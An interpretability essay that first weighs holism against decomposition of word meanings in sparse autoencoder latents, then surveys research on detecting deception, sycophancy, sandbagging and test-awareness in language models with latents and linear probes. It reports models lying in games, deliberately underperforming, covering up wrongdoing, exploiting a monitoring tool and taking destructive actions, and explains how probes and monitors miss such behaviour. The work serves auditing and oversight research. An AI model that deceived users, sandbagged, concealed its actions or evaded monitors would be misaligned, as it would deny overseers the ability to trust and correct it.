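According to holism, the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another, so a change to one changes the rest. A compromise would tie each word's meaning to only a few other words. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example of "chase", which might mean "try to catch". But without a criterion, it is hard to decide which connections belong to a word's meaning. "Bachelors are unmarried" seems true because of what "bachelor" means, yet W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that no scientifically respectable criterion separates such truths from ordinary facts.

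One objection to holism is that if all my beliefs about dogs contribute to what I mean by "dog", then someone who seems to disagree with me about whether dogs make good pets actually means something else by the word, so we aren't really disagreeing. Many holists reply that people can communicate as long as their meanings are similar.

### Grindrod's argument

Language models place words with similar meanings near one another. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, takes this to suggest a holist picture, in which a word's meaning depends on which other words are close to it. On this view, two models with different numbers of dimensions can represent the same meaning, because they can give a word the same neighbours. Grindrod does not claim that the holist picture must be true of human language.

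SAEs seem to support decomposition instead. Perhaps "king" has its meaning because its vector combines "masculine", "royal" and "leader", and its closeness to "queen" is only a result of that. Context could then add and remove parts. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "dangerous" from "lion" and add "cuddly".

One might even argue that decomposition has to be right:

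1. An SAE rebuilds a word's activation by adding up the contributions of latents.
2. So those contributions are parts of the activation.
3. The activation represents the word's meaning.
4. So the latents are parts of the word's meaning.

Grindrod rejects the last step. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and you could reuse them to rebuild many words. Each column would be part of a printed word but have nothing to do with the word's meaning. The analogy shows that the argument is invalid. But many latents, unlike the columns, have sensible labels, and Grindrod accepts this as some evidence for decomposition.

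Grindrod's main example is the word "growing" in a sentence from the opening of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator describes "growing grim" about the mouth. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a model with only one layer, four latents were noticeably active:

| What the latent responds to | Activation, as a percentage of its maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of "grow" | 45 |
| Words that come before "me", "myself" or "I" | 15 |
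| Words ending in "-ing" | 12 |
| Verbs to do with the human body | 8 |

Here, a single latent covers nearly all of the meaning of "grow", and the others represent its grammar and context. A decomposition of the word's meaning might instead contain something like "become" and "larger".

Grindrod also lists the labels of 25 random latents for Gemma-2-2B, including salt, air conditioning systems and a keyword in computer code. Another 25, from a Matryoshka SAE, look no more basic. Even the group of latents that training pushes hardest to be general includes one for a particular way of compiling code.

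Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarity as words and aren't more basic than words. A "salt" feature would then be one more neighbour of the word "salt".

### What is left of "red"

One of Fodor's objections to decomposition was that, after decades of work, few words apart from "bachelor" and "vixen" had convincing definitions. Grindrod answers that features come in degrees, so they might succeed where all-or-nothing definitions failed. Some philosophers also criticize Fodor's case. Pitt (1999), for example, doubts that the standard arguments against decomposition are as effective as people assume.

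Fodor's residuum problem is harder to answer. Anything red is coloured, so "coloured" should be part of the meaning of "red". If we take it away, what remains (the residuum) should be a meaning too. But it is hard to think of a property that distinguishes red things from other coloured things without already implying that they are coloured. If there is one, it picks out red things by itself, and "coloured" was never needed. Grindrod adds that an SAE makes the problem worse, because an analyst can also halve the "royal" part of "king", and it isn't clear what that would mean.

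An identity that Peng and colleagues use in their work on atomic features gives the problem a mathematical form. Let $c$ be the direction for "coloured" and $r$ the direction for "red", with strengths $z_c$ and $z_r$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_c\,c + z_r\,r = (z_c + \lambda z_r)\,c + z_r\,(r - \lambda c).$$

The two sides describe the same activation, and they use the same number of latents because "coloured" is active whenever "red" is. So the activations don't determine whether the direction for the red residuum is $r$, $r - c$ or $r - 2c$. The "red" latent is active on the same inputs in each case.

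This seems fairly harmless for an analyst who only wants to detect red things. It is a bigger problem for the claim that each direction is the meaning of a part, because the activations don't determine which of these directions is the right one.

### Larger tests

Grindrod acknowledges choosing "growing" because so few latents were active on it, and thinks decomposition is most likely to work on a clean example. I expect the opposite. An SAE can describe a word with very few latents when one of them covers the whole word, so choosing such an example favours finding a whole-word latent. The automatic labels are also unreliable. The fourth latent's label mentioned force and effort, but Grindrod found that its top passages included eyes fluttering shut.

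Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, ran a much larger test. They used HowNet, a database in which experts describe concepts with "sememes", meant to be basic units of meaning. For each sememe, they searched all the layers of a model for the latent where the words that activated it best matched the words that have that sememe in HowNet. In three models, a single latent was enough for only about 1% of sememes, and most needed more than six. This supports Grindrod's claim that latents usually aren't the basic meanings that decomposition requires.

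Hu and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion, that latents are finer components which combine to form sememes. But their latents may not combine as the parts of a definition do, where each added part narrows the set, as "unmarried" does to "adult male". Suppose a sememe applies to ten animals, and one latent is active on four of them and nothing else. Its precision is 1 and recall is 0.4, giving an F1 score of 0.57. Adding a latent for three of the other animals raises recall to 0.7 and F1 to 0.82, but this only extends a partial list of animals, without identifying what makes something an animal.

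The reported results look more like lists, because the combinations improved mainly in recall and sememes that apply to more words needed more latents. Hu and colleagues found that combinations spread over more layers didn't score higher, but a search with enough latents to choose from could still match many arbitrary sets of words. Repeating the search with shuffled sememes would show how much of the success this explains.

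Decomposition also predicts that a word keeps its parts when a compatible word is added, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active at the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's original latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar losses, so absorption probably isn't the main cause.

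These figures somewhat overstate the problem for decomposition. The test records only whether a latent is on or off, so losing a barely active one counts as much as losing the strongest. Some of the lost latents may also have had nothing to do with shovels, for example if they responded to a noun directly after "a". Still, an analyst can't treat the list of latents active at "shovel" as a definition that carries over to other phrases.

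### Whether stable features change the argument

Grindrod argues that larger dictionaries move further away from basic meanings, because an SAE with far more latents than words does not have to build many words from a few parts. Later evidence from Peng and colleagues weakens this argument, because their larger dictionaries kept many of the general latents. They also separated some meanings that a smaller dictionary had combined. One latent in the dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the dictionary of 131,072 had separate latents for them.

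But a feature that is atomic in Peng and colleagues' sense needn't have a simple meaning. The largest dictionary has a latent for hash browns, below more general ones for potatoes and food. Katz and Fodor would hardly have counted "hash browns" as an atomic concept. Stable features of this kind seem closer to Fodor's later view that even quite specific concepts have no parts.

These experiments are also a problem for Grindrod's network. In one model's dictionary of 32,768 latents, the directions for words with different beginnings, such as "ap" and "ad", had a median cosine similarity of 0.144. With 131,072 latents, it was 0.008. Peng and colleagues suggest that related latents are close together in smaller dictionaries because they still share a component, which a larger dictionary separates. If this also holds for meanings, related features in a good dictionary would be almost perpendicular,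 and their directions would no longer form a network of similarity. Grindrod could instead measure similarity by which latents are active together.

Closeness between words does not favour holism over decomposition either. Suppose "king" is the sum of "masculine" and "royal", and "queen" the sum of "feminine" and "royal". Their vectors will be similar because they share "royal", just as the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" share "blue". Decomposition therefore predicts the arrangement that Grindrod takes as a sign of holism.

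Grindrod worries more about whether features are countable, since each has to be a separate node in the network and there are infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod replies that most of these directions mean nothing, and that we shouldn't expect a concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is surely right, but some concepts do lie between others, as orange lies between red and yellow. The worry still doesn't seem serious, because Grindrod allows for some continuous meanings, and similarity can relate points on a continuous scale as well as separate nodes.

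Deciding when two latents count as the same feature is harder. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active in proportion to each other. The count also depends on how closely latents must correlate to be treated as a match. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 matching latents between the largest dictionaries for their two models when they required a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. If their theory is right, there is a definite, finite number of atomic features, which would give Grindrod the separate nodes, but that number can't be determined from current dictionaries.

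### The strong feature hypothesis

Some interpretability researchers share Grindrod's doubts. Grindrod cites a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but doubts the "strong feature hypothesis". The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that each direction stands for one thing people can understand. If it were true, a long enough list of latents would completely describe a model.

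The essay doubts the strong hypothesis for several reasons:

- It is unclear what counts as one concept. "Dog" could be a single concept or a collection of breeds.
- Some directions may matter only within a computation, like the counter in a program's loop, so the text that activates them wouldn't reveal what they do.
- A system can have knowledge that it doesn't represent anywhere. A chess program may choose a move by searching through thousands of continuations, with no component that represents why the move is good.
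- Saying that a model recognizes Arabic by means of an "Arabic" feature doesn't explain how the feature recognizes Arabic.

The essay also cites a story by Borges about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and can't see why this isn't a number system. A dictionary with a separate latent for everything would have the same defect, because it would treat every expression as non-compositional.

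In the comments, one reader pointed out that models might represent everything as directions even if people couldn't understand many of them, and doubted that current methods could tell whether this was the case or the hypothesis was false. The author suggested looking for structures that clearly have a function but don't fit the hypothesis, such as the circle of weekdays. Another reader asked whether ordinary MLP layers were already a counterexample, and the author agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation.

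The author later wrote that the essay should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, one can ask how the feature understands it, and so on without end. The author still considered it more defensible to claim that models work with atomic features while leaving open whether people can interpret them. Peng and colleagues' main postulate is such a claim. It is about the format of the activations, so evidence for it isn't yet evidence about what words mean.

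### What each view predicts for idioms and names

None of the three views of meaning is about SAEs, so they make predictions about a dictionary only if its latents correspond to meanings. With that assumption, one would expect roughly the following:

| View | "Die" | "Kick the bucket" | "Einstein" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Latents for simpler meanings, such as "alive" and "stop" | The same latents as "die", perhaps with "informal" | Latents for attributes, such as "physicist" |
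| Atomism | One latent | The same latent as "die" | A latent of his own |
| Holism | No particular latents, but neighbours such as "kill" | Neighbours such as "die" and "pass away" | Neighbours such as "Planck" and "relativity" |

On all three views, the idiom "kick the bucket" is no harder for a dictionary to represent than the verb "die". A latent that responds only to the idiom would represent its wording, or a shade of meaning that "die" lacks.

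Decomposition and atomism imply different results when an analyst intervenes on a model. If "die", "kill" and "kick the bucket" share a part such as "alive", changing that part should affect how the model continues all three. If "die" has no parts, the analyst should be able to change the model's output through the latent for "die", and should find no more basic latent that has the same effect.

Holism is harder to test because decomposition also predicts stable neighbours. The best evidence for holism would be an idiom that keeps the same neighbours in many models but whose latents differ every time a large enough dictionary is trained.

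## Deception and other concepts that safety audits look for

People learn the word "deception" as a whole, like most words, but philosophers define it in terms of simpler ideas. On the standard view, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to form a false belief (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). Safety auditors would like to detect deception from a model's activations, because a deceptive model could behave perfectly during testing.

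### Who believes what

Suppose a coding assistant has run a test, seen it fail, and tells the user that it passed. Write $A$ for the assistant, $B$ for the user and $p$ for "the test passed". If the assistant is trying to deceive the user, then

$$\text{Believes}(A, \text{not } p) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Intends}(A, \text{Believes}(B, p)).$$

(The standard definition also requires the attempt to succeed, but an auditor should care about failed attempts too.) Now suppose the user wrongly thinks the test passed and the assistant corrects the mistake:

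$$\text{Believes}(A, \text{not } p), \quad \text{Believes}(B, p) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Intends}(A, \text{Believes}(B, \text{not } p)).$$

The lie and the correction involve the same two agents, the same test result and its opposite, a belief and an intention. Latents for all of these could be active in both cases, so a list of active latents might not distinguish them. The cases differ in who believes what, which is a matter of binding. In this respect, deception is much more like "dogs chase cats" than "kick the bucket", because anyone who understands the parts and how they fit together understands the whole.

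Lying is a narrower concept than deception. Williams and colleagues describe lying as asserting something one doesn't believe. A footballer who feints deceives without lying, and a novelist writes false sentences without lying or deceiving.

Lying has the structure of exclusive-or. A model can believe a statement or its opposite, and it can assert the statement or deny it. It lies when its assertion doesn't match its belief. As with the two idioms and the two literal phrases, a linear probe can separate all the lies from all the honest answers only by using an interaction term, which means the model has already computed something about the mismatch. The task is easier if the model asserts the same thing in every test case, because then the probe only has to detect what the model believes.

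Whether language models have beliefs and intentions is controversial. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) takes the pragmatic view that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. On this view, a model could deceive without any internal component that represents its intention.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish levels of deception. A stick insect's camouflage is passive, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. Auditors worry most about the last kind, but it can be hard to tell which kind of deception a model is using. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the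 other applicants more critically. This avoided the penalty, but it could have been a trained reflex that involved no planning. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms, in which case there may be no common "deception" feature.

### Sycophancy, power-seeking and awareness of being tested

Sycophancy also depends on a mismatch. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) describe it as giving the answer a user prefers instead of the true one. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. An auditor therefore needs to know how the answer relates to both the user's opinion and the model's own assessment, but a latent for flattery would detect only the answer's tone.

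Whether an action is power-seeking depends on its purpose. An agent that requests access to a server may need it for its current task or may want to keep it for later. The request can be the same in both cases, and the difference may become visible only after many more steps. An activation during the request might not contain enough information to distinguish the two cases.

Awareness of being tested is a simpler concept than deception, since it is roughly one agent's belief about its present situation. An auditor still has to distinguish this belief from the ability to recognize text about tests. A model can discuss school exams without representing its current conversation as a test.

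### Safety-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for concepts including secrecy, manipulation, sycophantic praise, sudden betrayal and biding one's time. Many of the passages that activate these latents most strongly are about people. For the betrayal latent, they include one about a prosecutor who may go back on a promise and one about a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete.

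Strengthening these latents can change what Claude does. Researchers tested the secrecy and sycophantic praise latents, each at five times its maximum. With the secrecy latent strengthened, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. With the sycophantic praise latent strengthened, it congratulated a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", although it normally pointed out that the saying was old. As with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, such high values don't occur in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues also warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

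The most relevant example in "Scaling Monosemanticity" involved a latent that nobody had labelled as deception. Researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although it can't. Just before this answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Setting that latent to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Strengthening a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. An auditor who watched only latents with "deception" in their labels could have missed this case. But activity in the conflict latent doesn't by itself indicate a lie, because the passages that activate it most strongly include people facing honest dilemmas.

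Some latents could also raise false alarms. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions such as "How do you feel?", one of the most active latents was for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. They point out that a latent for harmful AI might also be active when a model describes itself as harmless.

### Latents that stayed silent while models lied

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested latents on lies that models told in a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, a board game in which players hide which side they are on. Each model received an invented transcript of earlier rounds that put it in the role of the hidden leader, and the other players then demanded to know its side. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a few times.

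The researchers then examined latents from the Gemma Scope SAEs. Four had automatic labels about deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news. All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active, and one would expect that in a game about secret roles even when the player is honest.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B. They strengthened and weakened more than 100 latents whose labels were related to deception, but none of these changes stopped the model from lying about its role in the game. Weakening a latent for bananas, by contrast, did stop it from mentioning bananas. However, if the deception latents were as inactive in Llama as in Gemma, weakening them would have had little effect. The game may also be a poor example of the deception that auditors care about,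 since a model that lies in it may just be playing its role.

A second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues had a more positive result. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, and compared the latents for responses that made the trade with those for refusals. The two groups formed visibly different clusters. But the latents that separated them best were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may only distinguish text about making a trade from text about declining to. The experiment supports looking at many latents together, but it is weak evidence that the latents detected deception.

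*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looks for the latents that differ most between truthful and deceptive instructions, rather than relying on labels. It reports that a few latents are almost completely on for one kind of instruction and off for the other. This is a better way to find candidates, but such a latent might represent the instruction to deceive, in which case it wouldn't help detect a model that lies without being told to.

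### How well deception probes transfer

Linear probes for deception face a similar problem. Researchers often train them by giving a model the same factual sentence after an instruction to pretend to be honest and after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with variations of this method. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, while the choice of layer and of facts explained less than 3% each.

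On ten sets of more realistic deception, the standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. The best single probe reached 0.721. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each set from those trained on specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, the average rose to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because they chose the probes using the test results. Tests on artificial data suggest that some of the gain would remain if an auditor knew the kind of deception in advance.

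Probes trained on examples from the test sets did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So the activations contain something that separates honest from deceptive answers within each set, but it may differ from set to set.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied what goes wrong when a probe is used in a new setting. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in role-play scenarios and tested it in three other situations. The probe scored 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when it wrote a report about the trade, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a test (sandbagging).

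Training the probe on only 8 to 15 principal components of the role-play activations (the directions in which those activations vary most) raised the scores to about 0.93 for the report and 0.83 for sandbagging. The components were chosen using labelled examples from the new setting, but the probe was still trained only on role-play. The role-play activations therefore already contained the useful information, but the original probe had relied on other components that worked only for role-play.

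Auditors don't usually have labelled examples from the new setting, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from its most and least active examples and rate how well it was likely to transfer. Keeping only the top-rated components raised the score to 0.881 for the report but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. Descriptions can evidently help choose directions, though the researchers didn't test whether the model uses these directions when it deceives.

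Some deception probes may succeed by detecting the situation rather than the lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes deception defined by context from deception defined by content. In one of its test sets, the honest and deceptive answers were identical, and only the instructions before them differed. The probes had been trained on examples of the same type, and all but one scored above 0.95. On role-play, where the deception was in the answers, the best score was 0.706. A probe that had learned only to detect instructions to deceive would show the same pattern.

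Moustafa and colleagues found cases where a probe was worse than useless. They trained probes on everyday fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. As an upper limit, they trained further probes on half of each test set, using activations from after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive. These are the AUROC scores for a layer two thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B:

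| What the model lies about | Probe trained on everyday lies | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question on a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 means that the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents everyday fabrications in the opposite way from false denials of hazardous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the probe may have partly learned to detect incautious answers. Because a false denial resembles a cautious refusal, such a probe would rate it as less deceptive than an honest answer.

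Unlike linear probes, quadratic probes can multiply activations together, so they could in principle detect a mismatch between belief and assertion. They did slightly worse than linear probes on Mistral and slightly better on Gemma-2-27B. This is some evidence that the failures aren't mainly due to using linear probes, though a quadratic probe may need more varied training examples to learn the right combination.

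Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are the hardest to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its usual threshold it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper suggests that the spontaneous lies were subtle. The threshold also contributed to the low detection rates, because one detector for the larger model ranked a lie above a truthful answer to the same question 72% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more lies but also raised more false alarms.

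Deceptive states may also be more varied than honest ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas. Rewording the question, sampling another answer or adding noise to the activations reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. In Gemma 3 12B, the internal states for deceptive choices were also less similar to one another (0.88, compared with 0.94 for honest choices). Yuan and colleagues infer that deception occupies narrower and less stable regions of activation space. Models chose honesty about 80% of the time, so deceptive choices may be less stable partly because they are exceptions. Whatever the reason, a single direction learned from a few examples might miss some deceptive states.

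### Probes for awareness of being tested

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish tests from real use. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829. The probe they used for further experiments, which generalized better, scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

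They applied this probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. If the model represents these prompts as tests, it may behave differently on them than in real use. But the probe also responded to mathematics questions from ordinary users, and the prompts it classified as tests often had more structured formatting. The probe may partly detect text that looks like an exam, even when the model doesn't believe it is being tested.

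Nguyen and colleagues also instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous subjects, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with relevant SAE latents recovered at most 25% of the lost accuracy. This isn't good evidence that those latents control underperformance, because steering with a latent for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that presented the situation as real use recovered 83%.

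### Latents in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has used several of these methods in the audits it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it used SAE latents, graphs of how latents influence one another, and models trained to answer questions about activations. It also weakened the model's representations of being tested. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse when it doesn't think it is being tested. But Anthropic notes that thinking about tests may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case weakening these representations would also make it less careful in real use.

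In April 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b* of an unofficial online summary, latents for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested helped to monitor transcripts from training. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the same summary, reports two episodes in which early versions of the model covered up wrongdoing while latents for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. In one, the model found a way to exploit a file-monitoring tool and called the trick "sneaky", and latents for backdoors and malware were also active.

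These are successes, since latents with relevant labels were active during real, unscripted misbehaviour. However, Anthropic applied the tools to behaviour it had already noticed, so these cases don't show how often the same latents would be inactive during unnoticed misbehaviour.

Internal methods have also revealed things that the models didn't write. In about 6.5% of the turns in Mythos Preview's audit, descriptions generated from the model's activations indicated that it thought it was in a safety test, although its text gave no sign of this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

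### Four explanations of a silent latent

Suppose a model lies and its "deception" latent stays silent. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts different results in further tests:

| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The latent responds to text about deception | Compare stories about liars with the model's own lies | Active on the stories, silent on the lies |
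| Several latents share the concept | Train a probe on all the latents together | The set detects new lies that no single latent does |
| The model represents deception, but not linearly | Compare linear and nonlinear probes on full activations, then patch | Only the nonlinear probe works, and patching changes whether the model lies |
| The model doesn't represent deception | Repeat all of these tests at several layers | Every test fails, although the model still deceives |

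The "text about deception" explanation is likely for automatically labeled latents, because the labels come from passages that strongly activate the latent, and those passages are mostly ordinary text. Such text can mention deception without deceiving anyone, as in "He lied to her about the money," and a lie such as "The test passed" can contain no word connected with deception. Even if testing supports this explanation, the auditor has learned only what the latent does, and the model could still represent its own deception in any of the other ways.

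To test whether several latents together represent the concept, the auditor should choose them using some kinds of deception and test them on others. With tens of thousands of latents, a classifier can easily find a combination that fits a few examples by chance. Moustafa and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of lie in Gemma-2-27B, and probes on the SAE's latents scored within 0.03 of probes on the full activations for all four kinds. The SAE had evidently kept most of the relevant information. But each kind of deception might use different latents, so a set chosen for bluffing could miss concealment.

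Nonlinear representation is harder to establish because, if an activation contains both what the model believes and what it asserts, a powerful nonlinear probe can compute the mismatch even if the model never does. Patching helps to test whether the model computes it too. The auditor takes two runs with the same facts and question, one in which the model lies and one in which it is honest, and copies only the part of the activation that the probe relies on from the lying run into the honest one. If the model then lies in the honest run, it probably uses that part to determine whether to lie.

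No finite set of tests can prove that a model doesn't represent deception. But Smith and colleagues explain how a model could deceive without a representation for detectors to find. One example is an enormous table of stored answers, some of which are lies. Nothing in the table has to distinguish the lies from the other answers. A more realistic example is a chess program like the one described earlier, which finds its tactics by search and doesn't have to represent them anywhere. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned to do so by reflex, without representing what Alice will believe.

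### What a silent result is worth

How much an auditor should learn from silence depends on how often the detector responds to real deception. Let $P$ be the probability, before the test, that the model is deceptive, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the rate of false alarms. If the detector stays silent, the probability becomes

$$\frac{P(1-t)}{P(1-t) + (1-P)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, leaving 855 honest models unflagged. If it detects 30% of the deceptive models, it misses 70, so the probability that an unflagged model is deceptive is $70/925$, or 7.6%, only a little below the original 10%. If it detects 90%, it misses 10, and the probability falls to $10/865$, or 1.2%.

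The next table adds the detection rates for spontaneous lies from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, combined with the same invented prior and false-alarm rate:

| Detection rate | Probability of deception after silence | Probability of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| 9% | 9.6% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 66.7% |

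At a detection rate of 2%, the detector flags deceptive models less often than honest ones, so an alarm lowers the probability of deception and no alarm slightly raises it.

Checking more latents helps only if their errors differ. Suppose an auditor checks five latents, each with a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent and all five are inactive, the probability of deception falls to about 2.4%. If all five respond to the same words in stories about liars, they will be inactive together, and the probability stays at 7.6%, the same as for one inactive latent.

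The same reasoning applies to other kinds of monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found no long-horizon strategic deception. It also describes the model as among the most capable tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, monitoring would catch deception less often, and finding none would be weaker evidence that none occurred.

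### What an auditor can do

To estimate a detection rate, an auditor needs positive controls, cases where the model is known to deceive. Good controls are hard to find. Smith and colleagues point out that a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a role, and that a prompt can change what a model believes, making an apparent lie an honest mistake. Fine-tuning a model to hold a known false belief doesn't always work, so the auditor has to check whether it did.

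Instructed lies are the easiest controls to collect, but they can be misleading. An auditor who measured a detection rate of 90% on them might conclude that a model the detector doesn't flag has only a 1.2% chance of being deceptive. If the real risk is spontaneous lies, and the detector catches 9% of those, the figure should be 9.6%. Auditors should therefore include several kinds of deception in their controls and report a detection rate for each. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that act as well as talk, because actions give better evidence of belief. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests passed, the report is much harder to explain as a mistake.

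Honest comparison cases matter just as much. For every lie about a failed test, the auditor could include an honest report of the failure, a correction of a user who thinks the test passed, and a story in which someone else lies about a test. A detector that responds to all of these may be responding to the topic or the parts of deception, not to who is deceiving whom.

The auditor should also run two linear probes, one on the full activations and one on the whole set of SAE latents. If only the first works, the SAE may have lost the information. The auditor can check by applying that probe to the reconstruction error, as in the proposed test of idioms. A low average error doesn't rule out this loss, because the missing part of an activation can be small and still contain the whole difference between an honest answer and a lie.
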